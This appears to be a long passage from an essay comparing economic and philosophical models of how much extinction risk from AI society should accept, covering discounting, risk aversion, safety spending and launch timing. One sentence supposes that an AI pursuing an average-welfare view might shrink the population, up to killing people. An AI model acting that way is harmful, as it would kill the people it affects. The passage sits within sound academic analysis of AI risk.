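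Less discounting now makes the gamble more attractive. At the lower discount rate, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption and half the mortality is about 91 percent at both γ = 2 and γ = 3. That figure depends heavily on the starting rate. Jones chose 0.55 percent, which the fall in mortality reduces to 0.05 percent, so the future becomes about eleven times as valuable. If the rate instead fell from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, the acceptable risk at γ = 2 would be about 52 percent. In a simpler example from Jones with no discounting, the same number of people are born each year but live twice as long, so the population doubles and a utilitarian would accept up to a 50 percent chance of extinction.

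These calculations assume that without AI the death rate would stay at 1 percent forever. If ordinary medicine also halved the rate, but 50 years later than AI would, the acceptable risk at γ = 2 with 10 percent growth would fall from 29 percent to about 20 percent. With a 20-year delay, it would fall to about 12 percent. The exception is therefore a much stronger argument against permanently banning the only route to longer lives than against giving up one of several routes.

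Jones also assumes that a 10 percent chance of extinction is no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Either way, each person faces a 10 percent chance of dying. Jones acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse, and anyone who does should accept less risk than the table allows.

The case for relinquishing AI could depend on whether it lowers mortality as well as raising growth. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. At γ = 2, the limit for an AI that only brings 10 percent growth is 4.9 percent, just below the lower estimate and about half the higher one. Both estimates are far below the 29 percent limit for an AI that also halves mortality.

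### Spending more on safety

Society may also be able to reduce the risk and then develop the technology. In the 2025 paper, Jones assumes that AI will arrive and calculates how much to spend on making it safer, again starting from the value of life. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than annual US output per person.

In the main example, AI has a 1 percent chance of causing extinction after ten years. Safety work could remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best amount averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, although in a third of them it was zero because the risk was tiny or spending reduced it too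 little. These figures count only people who are already alive. Including a future generation as large as the present population raises the best amount in the main example to 29.5 percent.

A 1 percent risk is below the limits in Jones's earlier model even at γ = 3. At that level, diminishing returns favor developing AI and spending a great deal on safety. Relinquishment becomes the better choice when the risk remaining after safety work exceeds the limit. For example, if the risk started at 20 percent and safety work could remove only half of it, the remaining 10 percent would be too high at γ = 2 unless AI also prolonged life.

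Delays in the benefits also reduce the acceptable risk. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that "weak links" will probably delay the large gains from AI, because tasks that machines can't yet perform hold back the rest of the economy. The same weak links may bring the dangers forward, since an attacker only has to damage one of them. If growth rose to 10 percent only 20 years after society had taken the risk, the acceptable risk in the second model at γ = 2 would fall from 4.9 percent to about 2.3 percent.

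### Why one model allows almost no risk

Growiec and Prettner (2026) find far lower limits in *The Economics of p(doom)* (slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe). They compare a world growing at 1.75 percent a year with one in which AI takes over the main economic decisions and growth is much faster. With 30 percent growth and a 3 percent discount rate, they find that the highest acceptable chance of immediate extinction is 45 percent under logarithmic utility, 0.28 percent at γ = 1.5 and about 0.001 percent at γ = 2.

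Their results differ from Jones's mostly because they place a much higher value on life. They set utility to 0 at a subsistence level of consumption, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level. At γ = 2, this makes a year of life worth about 47,000 years of consumption, compared with six years in Jones's models. The next table keeps their growth and discount rates but uses Jones's value of life in the last column.

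| γ | Growiec and Prettner | With a year of life worth six years of consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 8% |

With a more ordinary value of life, the limits on acceptable risk are well above zero, though still low enough to rule out a technology with a one-in-five chance of causing extinction. So the claim that a realistic degree of curvature rules out almost any risk is wrong.

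Growiec and Prettner also consider an AI that is certain to cause extinction, but only after a delay. At γ = 1.5, society should accept the AI if extinction is at least 196 years away. This follows from discounting, because at 3 percent a year everything after that date makes up only 0.28 percent of the future's value. Someone who gave later generations equal weight would reject the AI. Growiec and Prettner warn that γ describes how people spread their consumption over time and may not describe how willing humanity is to risk extinction.

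### Whether growth itself makes people safer

Diminishing returns to wealth can also be a reason to favor faster growth. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) start from the same premise, that richer people care more about safety relative to consumption, and conclude that stopping technological progress altogether could make a catastrophe inevitable.

In their main model, technology A sets the most that society could consume. Society consumes a fraction x of that and gives up the rest for safety, whether by spending money or by banning dangerous methods of production. The annual risk of catastrophe is proportional to

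A^α × x^β,

so it rises with technology and falls as society gives up more consumption. They assume that β is greater than α. This means that a society could become safer over time by holding its consumption steady and putting all further growth into safety.

Under the best policy, society gives up consumption until the benefit of a little more safety equals the welfare lost by consuming less. When γ is above 1, that loss shrinks as people get richer, while the value of keeping civilization alive levels off near a maximum, so society tolerates less and less risk. The annual risk first rises with technology and later falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. It falls fast enough for humanity to have some chance of surviving indefinitely. When γ is 1 or less, the risk falls too slowly or not at all, and a catastrophe is certain to happen eventually.

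In their example, γ is 1.5 and today's annual risk is 0.1 percent, which gives about a 65 percent chance of surviving indefinitely. If all technological progress stopped and the annual risk stayed at 0.1 percent, the chance of surviving even 1,000 years would be 37 percent. Jumping ten years ahead along the normal path would raise the chance of indefinite survival by about 0.7 percentage points.

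This is an argument against general stagnation, which is different from giving up one technology. In this model, a richer society would adopt safety measures that include bans on dangerous methods, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner say their result is not an argument against regulating risky technologies. A country could ban a dangerous kind of virus research with little effect on its growth. Giving up AI might sacrifice much more safety if AI would be the main source of future wealth and of better defenses against other threats.

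The result also depends on the danger coming from having a technology, as with nuclear weapons, which could lead to war in any year. Jones instead treats AI as a single gamble that society takes when it adopts the technology. If the danger comes from making discoveries, stopping is the safest choice, and going faster or slower may not change the risk because society takes the same gambles either way. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also assume good policy, but a government that ignores the danger might let risk keep rising as the economy grows.

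### More people instead of richer people

On the total utilitarian view, the diminishing returns to wealth do not apply to extra people. The forum post adds extra people to Jones's first model by letting the population grow at a rate n while the AI is running. It suggests that AI might make this possible through better medicine, the settlement of other planets or digital minds. The rule for when to stop becomes

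v(c) = g / (δ − n).

Population growth cancels out part of the risk. With 10 percent economic growth, a 1 percent annual risk and 0.5 percent population growth, society should run the AI until v reaches 20. At γ = 2 that takes about 11 years instead of 4.5, and the total chance of extinction rises from 4 percent to about 10 percent. If the population grows by 1 percent a year, society should never stop. After 500 years humanity would almost certainly be extinct, but if it survived there would be about 150 times as many people, so the expected population would be the same as at the start.

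Risk aversion about value itself would limit this somewhat. REU with k = 2 squares the chance of survival, so a 1 percent annual risk counts as about 2 percent, and population has to grow twice as fast to cancel it.

The ceiling on the value of each person's consumption matters even less if humanity could settle the galaxy. Suppose that relinquishing a technology keeps humanity on Earth but gives everyone infinite consumption, worth 7 per person at γ = 2. Developing it successfully would produce ten times as many people, each consuming what an average American does today, worth 6. The totals are 60 for success and 7 for relinquishing, so developing the technology is better unless the probability of catastrophe exceeds about 88 percent. With a billion times as many people, almost any chance of success would justify developing it.

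That comparison assumes that the larger population requires the dangerous technology. If people could settle the galaxy without it, though more slowly, extinction would destroy a vast future under either choice. The technology would again mainly make people richer sooner, and the size of the future would be a reason for caution, as it was when Jones lowered the discount rate. A supporter of relinquishment who accepts the total view therefore has to argue that humanity could reach most of the same population without the technology.

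Another way to avoid this conclusion is to reject the total view. Growiec and Prettner describe a family of views on which the size of the population, N, counts as N^ν. The exponent ν is 1 on the total view and 0 on an average view, where only the welfare of the typical person matters and the ceiling on wealth applies at any scale. Intermediate values help surprisingly little. At ν = ½, a billion times as many people would still be about 32,000 times as valuable, and the break-even probability would be above 99.99 percent. The average view has its own problems. It assigns no value to adding happy people whose lives are merely typical, and Growiec and Prettner point out that an AI pursuing it might try to keep the population small, by anything from birth control to killing.

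One could also count only the people who are already alive. Vast future populations would then be no reason to gamble, and the limit on what wealth can do for each person would still apply in full. But people alive today would still benefit from living longer, so the mortality exception would also apply, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued for developing AI on the basis of their life expectancy.

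## The case for relinquishing from other people's aversion to risk

Whoever develops a technology that could end humanity takes that risk on behalf of everyone else, and many of those people may be more cautious than the ones who decide. Under expected utility theory, people who disagree about the gamble must disagree about the probabilities or about how good the outcomes would be. Under REU, they can agree about both and still reasonably disagree about the gamble. So a government that decides whether to permit the technology must also decide whose attitude to risk to use. Buchak and Pettigrew both think it should lean toward the more cautious. Their arguments could support relinquishment even if the members of the government would gladly take the gamble themselves, and even if the benefits had no diminishing returns.

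### The Risk Principle

Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, proposed the Risk Principle for choosing on another person's behalf. Under this principle, the chooser should use that person's own attitude to risk if they know it, and otherwise assume that the person has "the most risk-avoidant attitude within reason."

In her paper on climate change, Buchak gives the example of a carpool driver who discovers that the back seatbelts don't work. The driver needs the passengers' permission to drive them without working belts, but not to fix the belts and arrive late, even if it turns out that they would all have preferred to take the risk and leave on time. This default toward caution doesn't apply to preferences about outcomes. For example, someone buying ice cream for a friend can choose vanilla because of a faint memory that the friend once ordered it.

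The words "within reason" keep the principle from turning into maximin. Buchak thinks it would be unreasonable for someone who values a career in music ten times as much as one in law to choose law if they had a 98 percent chance of succeeding in music. Her rough limit on caution, a k of about 2.6, gives the better half of the possibilities a weight of 1/6 and the worse half 5/6. With that attitude, Sheila would choose 17 new species for certain over an even chance of 100 or none.

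Buchak notes that the figure roughly matches a finding about medical care, where people choosing between outcomes for a group gave similar extra weight to the worse-off half. That finding is about fairness between patients, so it bears on risk only if fairness and risk are related. Buchak (2026) has since argued in a conference lecture that taking risks for another person is closely connected to distributing benefits and burdens among people.

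It is not obvious why caution should be the default. If things go badly, people can complain that the decision-maker took too much risk, but if things go well, they could equally complain that a bolder choice would have made them better off. Buchak concedes that she doesn't know why only the first complaint should count, and relies on the principle's fit with ordinary practice. But in the seatbelt case, caution delays the passengers by only a few minutes. If a technology that would have cured people's diseases is given up, they could die, and they might reasonably complain about that.

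### From climate policy to dangerous technologies

We can't ask future people how they feel about risk, and Buchak thinks we can't assume that they will resemble us. They also haven't authorized us to decide for them, the way voters authorize officials. She therefore concludes that we should treat them as very risk averse, which leads to her Future Risk-Avoidance Principle: when a decision mainly affects a large group of future people, we should give much more weight to its worse possible consequences than to its better ones.

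In Buchak's climate example, strict emission limits are better for future people at k = 2.5. But people alive today would lose less from drastic warming, 1,000 units of utility instead of 10,000. Even at k = 2.5, they would prefer unrestricted emissions, which are worth about 320 to each of them, compared with −25 for the limits. Buchak considers a rule under which nobody may face a risk that they would refuse, but she does not commit to it, because it would completely ignore people who are less cautious. She argues that future people are at least as numerous as present people and have more at stake, so their preferences must count at least as heavily.

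One simple way to balance the two groups is to add up what each person gains or loses. If present people are risk neutral and future people have a k of 2.5, each present person prefers free emissions by 435 units and each future person prefers the limits by about 516. The total therefore narrowly favors the limits when the groups are the same size, and favors them by more if there are more future people.

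Risk attitudes matter so much here because society gets only one try at a gamble that could end in extinction, so the results can't average out. Buchak compares a coin flip for $10 or nothing with a sure $4. Cautious and bold people may disagree about a single flip, but over a long series nearly all of them would choose to flip, because the average payoff per flip will almost certainly be close to $5.

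Under this principle, society should use a k of about 2.6 when deciding whether to develop a dangerous technology. The highest acceptable chance of extinction is then 23.5 percent if relinquishing secures half the value of success. But if relinquishing secures only a tiny share of that value, even this much caution barely lowers the acceptable risk. Buchak's limit on reasonable caution therefore limits how strongly the argument supports a ban, unless development could also lead to a miserable future.

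Buchak leaves open what to do when a policy could have wonderful consequences for present people, who are known to be fairly willing to take risks, and terrible consequences for future people. A technology that enriches one generation and leaves a lasting danger to the next could easily be such a case.

### The precautionary principle

Buchak presents her view as a replacement for the precautionary principle, which appears in many environmental agreements. Under the weak form of the principle, scientific uncertainty about a serious harm is no excuse for failing to take precautions. Under the strong form, we must take precautions against any serious harm we can't rule out. The strong form seems to require relinquishing any technology that might cause extinction.

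*Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* describes the familiar objection that precautions can cause harm too, so the strong form of the principle would also forbid them. If giving up a technology might leave humanity defenseless against a pandemic, the principle forbids both developing it and giving it up. In *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, Stefánsson (2018) proved results showing how hard it is to reconcile the principle with any trade-off between catastrophic risks and more ordinary goods. People make such trade-offs all the time. Air travel, for example, slightly raises the chance of a devastating pandemic.

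REU can compare two options that both have catastrophic worst cases. Suppose that developing a technology carries a 10 percent chance of extinction and relinquishing it carries a 5 percent chance. Successful development is worth V, and relinquishing without a catastrophe is worth 0.9V. Development has the higher expected utility, 0.9V compared with 0.855V. With r(0.5) = 1/6, relinquishing has the higher REU, about 0.79V compared with 0.76V. But if relinquishing without a catastrophe were worth only 0.8V, its REU would fall to 0.70V and society should develop the technology. Whether the precaution is worth taking therefore depends on how much value society would give up, which the strong precautionary principle can't explain.

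Buchak (2023), in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments*, distinguishes two reasons for focusing on the worst case: ambiguity aversion and the kind of risk aversion that REU describes. Better evidence about the technology could remove the ambiguity, and with it that reason for a permanent ban, but a risk-averse society might still reject the technology once it knew the exact odds.

### The roped climbers

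Pettigrew argues for a softer version of the Risk Principle, starting from a case in which the decision-maker does know what the others want. Eight climbers are roped together on a mountain. Their leader has reached a dangerous section where a fall would pull everyone down and badly injure them. The weather is changing, and there is no time to consult the others. The leader knows that all eight agree on the chance of a fall, the value of reaching the summit and how bad an injury would be. Five would go on, but three are risk averse enough to want to turn back. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, which suggests that cautious people's attitudes should get extra weight when others might come to harm.

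He does not think the most cautious person should always prevail. Some people reasonably think the dangers of nuclear power outweigh its benefits, yet a government may build nuclear plants if the great majority disagree. He also objects to Buchak's treatment of evidence. If there is only a one-in-a-million chance that someone would refuse a risk, he thinks it's absurd to choose as if they would. Buchak allows that sufficient evidence might take the place of knowledge, which would narrow this disagreement. Finally, he limits the principle to cases where someone might be harmed. A traveler may choose a holiday in Bucharest, which will be either good or wonderful, over one in Budapest, which is sure to be very good, even if a more cautious companion would prefer Budapest.

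Pettigrew suggests combining a group's attitudes by taking a weighted average of its members' risk functions, with larger weights for the more risk averse. He doesn't say how much larger, though this can determine what the group should do. Suppose the summit is worth 1, turning back 0.7 and an injury 0, and that the chance of reaching the summit safely is 80 percent. Going on is worth 0.8 to the five risk-neutral climbers and, if the other three have a k of 2, 0.64 to them. An equally weighted average gives 0.74, so the group should go on. For turning back to be the better choice, each cautious climber would have to count more than about 2.8 times as much as each of the others.

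The same method sets a higher limit on the acceptable risk from a dangerous technology than Buchak's default does. Suppose half the people in a society are risk neutral, half have a k of 2, and relinquishing secures half the value of success. If everyone is weighted equally, the highest acceptable chance of extinction is 38 percent. If each cautious person counts twice, it is 35 percent. Both are well above Buchak's 23.5 percent. However, a society with more cautious people would have a lower limit, and Pettigrew cites evidence that most people are risk averse.

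### Harm without consent

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, agree that many people will want the climbers to turn back, but think that a duty to avoid significant risks of harm without consent explains this better. That duty also fits other cases. A doctor may perform a risky operation that is beneficial on average if the patient consents, without first asking how the patient feels about risk. Someone may give a friend a raffle ticket instead of its value in cash, even though the friend might be risk averse, because the ticket can't harm anyone.

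Pettigrew can answer the medical case, since a patient's agreement is good evidence that the patient accepts the risk. He can also answer the raffle case, because his principle applies only where someone might come to harm. But once he adds that restriction, the aim of avoiding harm seems to explain much of the principle's appeal, and the climbers example no longer clearly supports giving extra weight to risk aversion.

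This other explanation hardly helps the case for development. Extinction would kill billions of people who never agreed to the risk, so a duty to avoid significant risks of harm without consent would count against the technology even if everyone were risk neutral. But the argument for relinquishment would then not depend on risk aversion. Such a duty might also forbid too much, because a government could never get everyone's consent to nuclear power, or to most other things it does. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh don't claim that the duty exists, only that it explains people's intuitions more naturally.

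They also ask why other people's attitudes to risk should matter at all. If someone's attitude is only a personal judgment about how to pursue goals, they see little reason for others to defer to it when protecting that person's interests. They allow that legal proxies and elected representatives may be exceptions. The exception for elected representatives would cover many of the people who might decide whether to permit a dangerous technology, but those people represent today's voters, not future generations.

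Anyone who wants to take account of other people's attitudes could treat them all equally. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh suggest using the average of all reasonable attitudes, or ranking one option above another only if every reasonable attitude supports that ranking. Suppose reasonable attitudes run from a fairly bold k of ½ to Buchak's cautious limit, and relinquishing secures half the value of success. All of them then favor development if the chance of extinction is below 23.5 percent and relinquishment if it is above 75 percent, but the second rule gives no answer between those figures.

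### When the choice changes who will exist

A decision about a major technology will affect who meets whom and when they have children, so within a few generations the people alive will be completely different from those who would have lived had the decision gone the other way. The philosopher Derek Parfit called the resulting puzzles the non-identity problem. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh argue that the problem is worse if the right choice depends on future people's attitudes to risk, because the choice may also change those attitudes.

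In their example, someone can have a child during their turbulent twenties or wait until their stable thirties. The earlier child would have an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life and would grow up risk averse. The later child would be a different person, certain to have a satisfied life, and would grow up to love risk. Suppose a very happy life is worth 10, a very unhappy one −10 and a satisfied one 2. If the earlier child has a k of 2, the gamble is worth −10 + ¼ × 20, or −5, by that child's attitude to risk, so waiting is better. If the later child has a k of ½, the same gamble is worth about 4.1 by that child's attitude, so having the earlier child is better. Whichever child the parent has, the other choice is better by that child's attitude to risk.

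One could instead judge each option by the risk attitude of the child who would exist under it. The earlier child then scores −5 and the later child 2, so the parent should wait, which seems sensible. But Kowalczyk and Venkatesh give another example where this approach goes wrong. A parent must choose between a suburb, where the child will grow up risk averse, and a city, where the child will grow up risk loving. In both places the child has an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life, but either life would be slightly better in the suburb. If the suburb adds half a unit to each outcome, the risk-averse child's prospects there score −4.5, while the risk-loving child's prospects in the city still score 4.1. On this approach, the parent should choose the city, even though either life would be worse there.

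A dangerous technology could produce the same puzzles. If people who grow up under a ban become more cautious, and people who grow up with the technology become bolder, each society will endorse its ancestors' decision, so we can't decide whether to ban the technology by consulting their attitudes. If the effects are reversed, each society will wish its ancestors had chosen differently.

Pettigrew's partial answer is to avoid the risk if every population that might exist would be cautious enough to reject it. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh doubt that this condition will often hold, and point out that the puzzles return if the possible populations are cautious to different degrees. Buchak's default assigns the same attitude to everyone, so it avoids the instability as long as nobody can predict how the decision will change people's attitudes. But she defends the default by asking who could reasonably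 complain, and someone who has a worthwhile life only because a gamble was taken may have no complaint about it. A person whose life contains more suffering than good could still object. The argument is therefore stronger when the danger is a miserable future than when it is a future merely less good than the alternative.

### Each person's prospects or the total

Mogensen raises a further problem about how to apply an attitude to risk to a group. One method is to work out how good a gamble is for each person, using that person's own risk function, and then add up the results. The other is to add up everyone's welfare in each outcome and apply a shared risk function to the total. When the population is fixed and everyone agrees on the probabilities, the two methods give the same answer under expected utility theory but may give different answers under REU.

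His example divides the four Allais gambles between two people, Afryea and Beom-seok.

| | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble E: Afryea | $1 million | $5 million | $0 |
| Gamble E: Beom-seok | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Gamble F: Afryea | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Gamble F: Beom-seok | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Let both people have r(x) = x², and let $0, $1 million and $5 million be worth 0, 1 and 2 units of welfare, as before. Afryea's prospects are worth 0.9901 under E and 1 under F. Beom-seok's are worth 0.0121 under E and 0.02 under F. So both prefer F, and the total value of their prospects is also higher under F.

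But whichever ticket comes up, total welfare is the same under both gambles. It is 3 on tickets 90 to 99 and 1 on all the others. The gambles differ only in who gets what. If the total is what matters, E and F are equally good under any risk function. Mogensen argues that someone who respects the attitudes of Afryea and Beom-seok must choose F. Choosing E would ignore what they both want for themselves, which he compares to paternalism. Yet a consequentialist, who holds that only the goodness of outcomes matters morally, has no reason to prefer F.

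This is a problem for Pettigrew because he applies a collective risk function to total welfare. He replies that any plausible theory that aims at the greatest total welfare will sometimes override what everyone prefers. In his example, Ann is risk neutral and Bob is slightly risk averse, with a k of 1.4. A fair coin decides the payoffs.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Option A: Ann | 12 | −8 |
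| Option A: Bob | 0 | 0 |
| Option B: Ann | 1 | 1 |
| Option B: Bob | 12 | −8 |

Ann prefers A, which is worth 2 to her on average, to B, which gives her 1. Bob also prefers A, which gives him 0, because the gamble in B is worth about −0.42 to him. But total welfare is 12 or −8 under A and 13 or −7 under B. B produces more welfare however the coin lands, so a utilitarian with any risk function should choose B, even though Ann and Bob both prefer A.

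Pettigrew added in *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023) that a decision-maker primarily has to justify to people the choice of risk attitude, rather than the decision itself. He compares this with choosing probabilities. Suppose Asa thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a stock index will rise, and Bea thinks there is a 25 percent chance. They have the same evidence, and both estimates are reasonable. Utilitarianism doesn't determine which probability someone deciding for them should use, so the decision-maker can look for one that is justifiable to both. Pettigrew thinks the same goes for attitudes to risk, and that looking for one this way does not change how good the outcomes are.

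Mogensen is not convinced. If many risk functions are reasonable and only good outcomes matter, a consequentialist should conclude that any of them is permissible. A duty to use the one that suits the people affected must have a non-consequentialist basis, such as respect for persons. Someone who chose E couldn't defend it to Afryea and Beom-seok by pointing to their shared attitude, because E would have been just as acceptable under any other attitude. Pettigrew's example doesn't answer this point, because option B overrides Ann and Bob but at least produces more total welfare, whereas E produces no more than F.

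### People who might never exist

If respect requires adding up each person's prospects, it is hard to apply to a technology that changes who will exist. Suppose someone would live only if the technology succeeded. To calculate that person's REU, we would need to know their welfare if it failed, but then they would not exist. The same problem arises with expected utility, but there we can use the expected total instead, because it equals the sum of each person's expected utility whenever the population is fixed. For REU, Mogensen's example shows that using the total can mean ignoring what everyone affected wants.

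One solution is to give people who never exist a welfare of zero. Some philosophers accept this, but Mogensen finds it as incredible as saying that logic has a temperature. Another solution is to work out each person's prospects assuming a particular population exists, add them up, and then apply the risk function again to the uncertainty about which population will exist. Mogensen tests this with an example from Timothy Luke Williamson that has three equally likely states. A dash means the person never exists.

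| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afryea | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Beom-seok | — | 0 | 10 |
| Csaba under gamble G | 0 | 0 | — |
| Csaba under gamble H | 0 | 0 | 1 |

H differs from G only in giving Csaba a life worth living in state 3, so it would be strange to prefer G. Suppose everyone has r(x) = x². Under G, each state has a different population, and the totals are 4, 10 and 10. G has a two-thirds chance of improving on the worst total by 6, so it is worth 4 + (2/3)² × 6, or about 6.67.

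Under H, states 2 and 3 contain the same three people, so the method groups those states together. Given that this population exists, Afryea and Beom-seok each have an even chance of 10 or 0, which is worth 2.5 per person. Csaba has an even chance of 1 or 0, which is worth 0.25. These values sum to 5.25, although the actual total would be 10 in state 2 and 11 in state 3. H is then worth 4 + 4/9 × 1.25, or about 4.56. Adding a worthwhile life makes the gamble look much worse because the method discounts the three people's prospects twice, once for uncertainty about how good their lives would be and again for uncertainty about whether they will exist.

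Mogensen knows of no rule that respects people's attitudes to risk when the population is fixed and also gives acceptable results when it varies. Another option is to count only people who are certain to exist, and to treat the effects on everyone else as a separate, impersonal part of morality. He thinks this is reasonable, but it makes respect for other people's attitudes largely irrelevant to the long-run future, where Buchak's argument for caution was supposed to apply.

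The argument still applies to everyone alive today, who would be the people killed if a technology caused extinction soon. But we can ask them about their attitudes to risk, so there is less need for the cautious default. Suppose a technology would double someone's remaining years if it succeeded and kill them immediately if it failed, and that each year is worth the same. With Buchak's most cautious reasonable attitude, that person would accept up to a 23.5 percent chance of death. With a less cautious attitude (k = 1.5), the limit would be 37 percent. Someone with only weeks to live might accept almost any risk if success would cure them.

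## The case for developing because restraint is also a gamble

Giving up a dangerous technology is the safe choice only if people are safe without it. About 170,000 people die every day from disease, aging and other causes, and nearly everyone alive today will be dead within a century unless medicine improves enormously. A society that gives up a technology able to prevent most of those deaths is gambling too. Bostrom (2026) makes this argument about AI that far surpasses human abilities in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He thinks building it is better compared to risky heart surgery for a patient who will soon die without it than to Russian roulette, as other writers have done.

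His calculations count only people who are alive now. He calls this the person-affecting perspective and leaves for future work the impersonal perspective, which also counts everyone who might live later. In his models, extinction is therefore bad only because everyone alive dies early, and the loss of all later generations has no weight. He also leaves out futures worse than death.

### Never or now

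In the simplest model, society either launches superintelligence immediately or never does. Without it, people have 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, new medicine keeps everyone's annual risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That risk is about 0.07 percent, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once. With x as the chance of failure, launching raises life expectancy as long as

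(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

so the break-even probability is about 97 percent.

Bostrom treats risk aversion as diminishing returns to quality-adjusted life-years, which count a year in poor health as less than a full year. He uses CRRA utility with γ = 0.26, which makes a life of 1,400 years worth about 14 times as much as one of 40 years, instead of 35 times, and lowers the break-even probability to about 93 percent. Under REU with k = 2 and no diminishing returns, it is about 83 percent. Even at the limit of what Buchak considers reasonable caution, it is about 75 percent.

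Other assumptions matter more than risk aversion. The table shows how the break-even probability changes if success adds fewer years, or if people discount later years of their own lives at 3 percent a year.

| Life expectancy after success | No risk aversion | γ = 0.26 | REU with k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97% | 93% | 83% |
| 80 years | 50% | 40% | 29% |
| 60 years | 33% | 26% | 18% |
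| 1,400 years, discounted | 44% | 35% | 25% |
| 1,400 years, discounted, with life twice as good | 72% | 61% | 47% |

Discounting has such a large effect because most of the benefit comes centuries from now. At a discount rate of 3 percent, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth only about 33 undiscounted years, while one of 40 years is worth about 18.

### What an extra century is worth

The value γ = 0.26 comes from studies of how people value length of life and health. These studies typically find that the value of a life is proportional to its length raised to a power between 0.65 and 0.85, so γ is between 0.15 and 0.35. Within that range, the break-even probability for 1,400 years varies only between 90 and 95 percent. But people's choices about ordinary lifespans are weak evidence about the value of a thousandth year of life, just as today's spending is weak evidence about the value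 of a millionfold increase in wealth.

These values of γ also imply that people would take some alarming gambles. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. Someone with γ = 0.26 would refuse it too, but would accept it if the chance of death were 40 percent. The next table shows what more cautious answers would imply.

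| Highest chance of death accepted to double one's remaining years | Implied γ | Break-even probability for 1,400 years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 97% |
| 40% | 0.26 | 93% |
| 10% | 0.85 | 42% |
| 1% | 0.986 | 5% |

If many people would refuse more than a 10 percent chance of death, then 0.26 is too low for them, or something else explains their refusal. REU could explain their refusal only with a k of about 6.6, far above Buchak's limit. They might also be thinking of their children, or they might not believe the extra years would be good.

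One can't use Jones's γ of 2 for years of life, because when γ is 1 or more, this utility function makes immediate death infinitely bad. No one should then accept any chance of it, even to cross a road. But a different function could cap the value of a long life. Bostrom discusses an extreme version, the "full cup" view, that it is bad to die before about 70 but not much better to live far beyond it. On this view, a 30-year-old who expects to reach 70 anyway should accept almost no risk of death for a longer life, but could still accept a risk of up to 50 percent to double the quality of those 40 years.

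He rejects this view because he thinks it confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that now come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people want to keep living, but it doesn't show how much they would risk for another thousand years.

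### Waiting for a safer launch

In Bostrom's fuller models, society can also wait while safety research reduces the risk. The cost of waiting is that people keep dying. If nobody discounts the future, society should launch once the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r),

where m₀ is the annual death rate before the launch, m₁ is the rate after a successful one, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. With life expectancies of 40 and 1,400 years and a risk that shrinks by a tenth each year, the right moment comes at a risk of about 19 percent. Another year of safety work would then cut the risk by about 2 percentage points. But 2.5 percent of people would die during that year, and since the launch has an 81 percent chance of success, this also costs the average person about 2 points of their chance of a very long life. If the risk starts at 50 percent, the wait is 9.4 years.

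Risk aversion makes the best wait somewhat longer. Suppose again that the risk starts at 50 percent and shrinks by a tenth each year, but people discount at 3 percent and life after success is twice as good. Without diminishing returns, the best wait is 6.7 years, and the risk at launch is about 25 percent. With γ = 0.26, the wait is 8.4 years and the risk is about 21 percent. If we instead apply REU with k = 2 to the chance of catastrophe, the wait is about 12 years and the risk is 14 percent.

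Bostrom describes permanent restraint as a corner case. In his model, never launching is best only when safety work makes no progress. Without discounting, the risk of catastrophe must also be extremely high, and 99 percent is the only value he tries that is high enough. When the model includes discounting, a better life after success, and γ = 0.26, a risk of 80 percent is enough.

Some of the waits, though, are so long that they hardly differ from a ban. If the risk starts at 99 percent and shrinks by a thousandth of its value each year, the best wait in that version is 335 years. At current death rates, a person alive today would have about a 1 in 4,000 chance of living to see the launch.

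These models favor waiting over relinquishing because they assume that any progress in safety will continue until the risk is acceptable. If safety work could never bring the risk below 70 percent, someone who would accept a risk of at most 61 percent should give up the technology, no matter how long they were willing to wait.

Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after AI systems with general human-level abilities first exist, because researchers can then study those systems directly. He therefore suggests moving quickly to that point and then pausing before full deployment, usually for months or a few years. In several of his scenarios, he assumes researchers can cut the risk at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first few months. The policy depends on that assumption and on developers being able to pause then, when competitors may be only months behind.

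### Why Jones's limits are lower

At γ = 2, Jones's limit is 7.1 percent even for infinite wealth, while Bostrom's is 93 percent for a 1,400-year life at γ = 0.26. But the two values of γ measure different things, because Jones's applies only to consumption within a year. Apart from discounting, Jones counts each extra year of life in full, so Bostrom is more risk averse about length of life. If AI also halves the death rate, Jones's limit is about 30 percent.

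Most of the remaining gap arises because Bostrom's AI multiplies life expectancy by 35 instead of doubling it. If it only doubled life expectancy, from 40 years to 80, his limit would be 40 percent.

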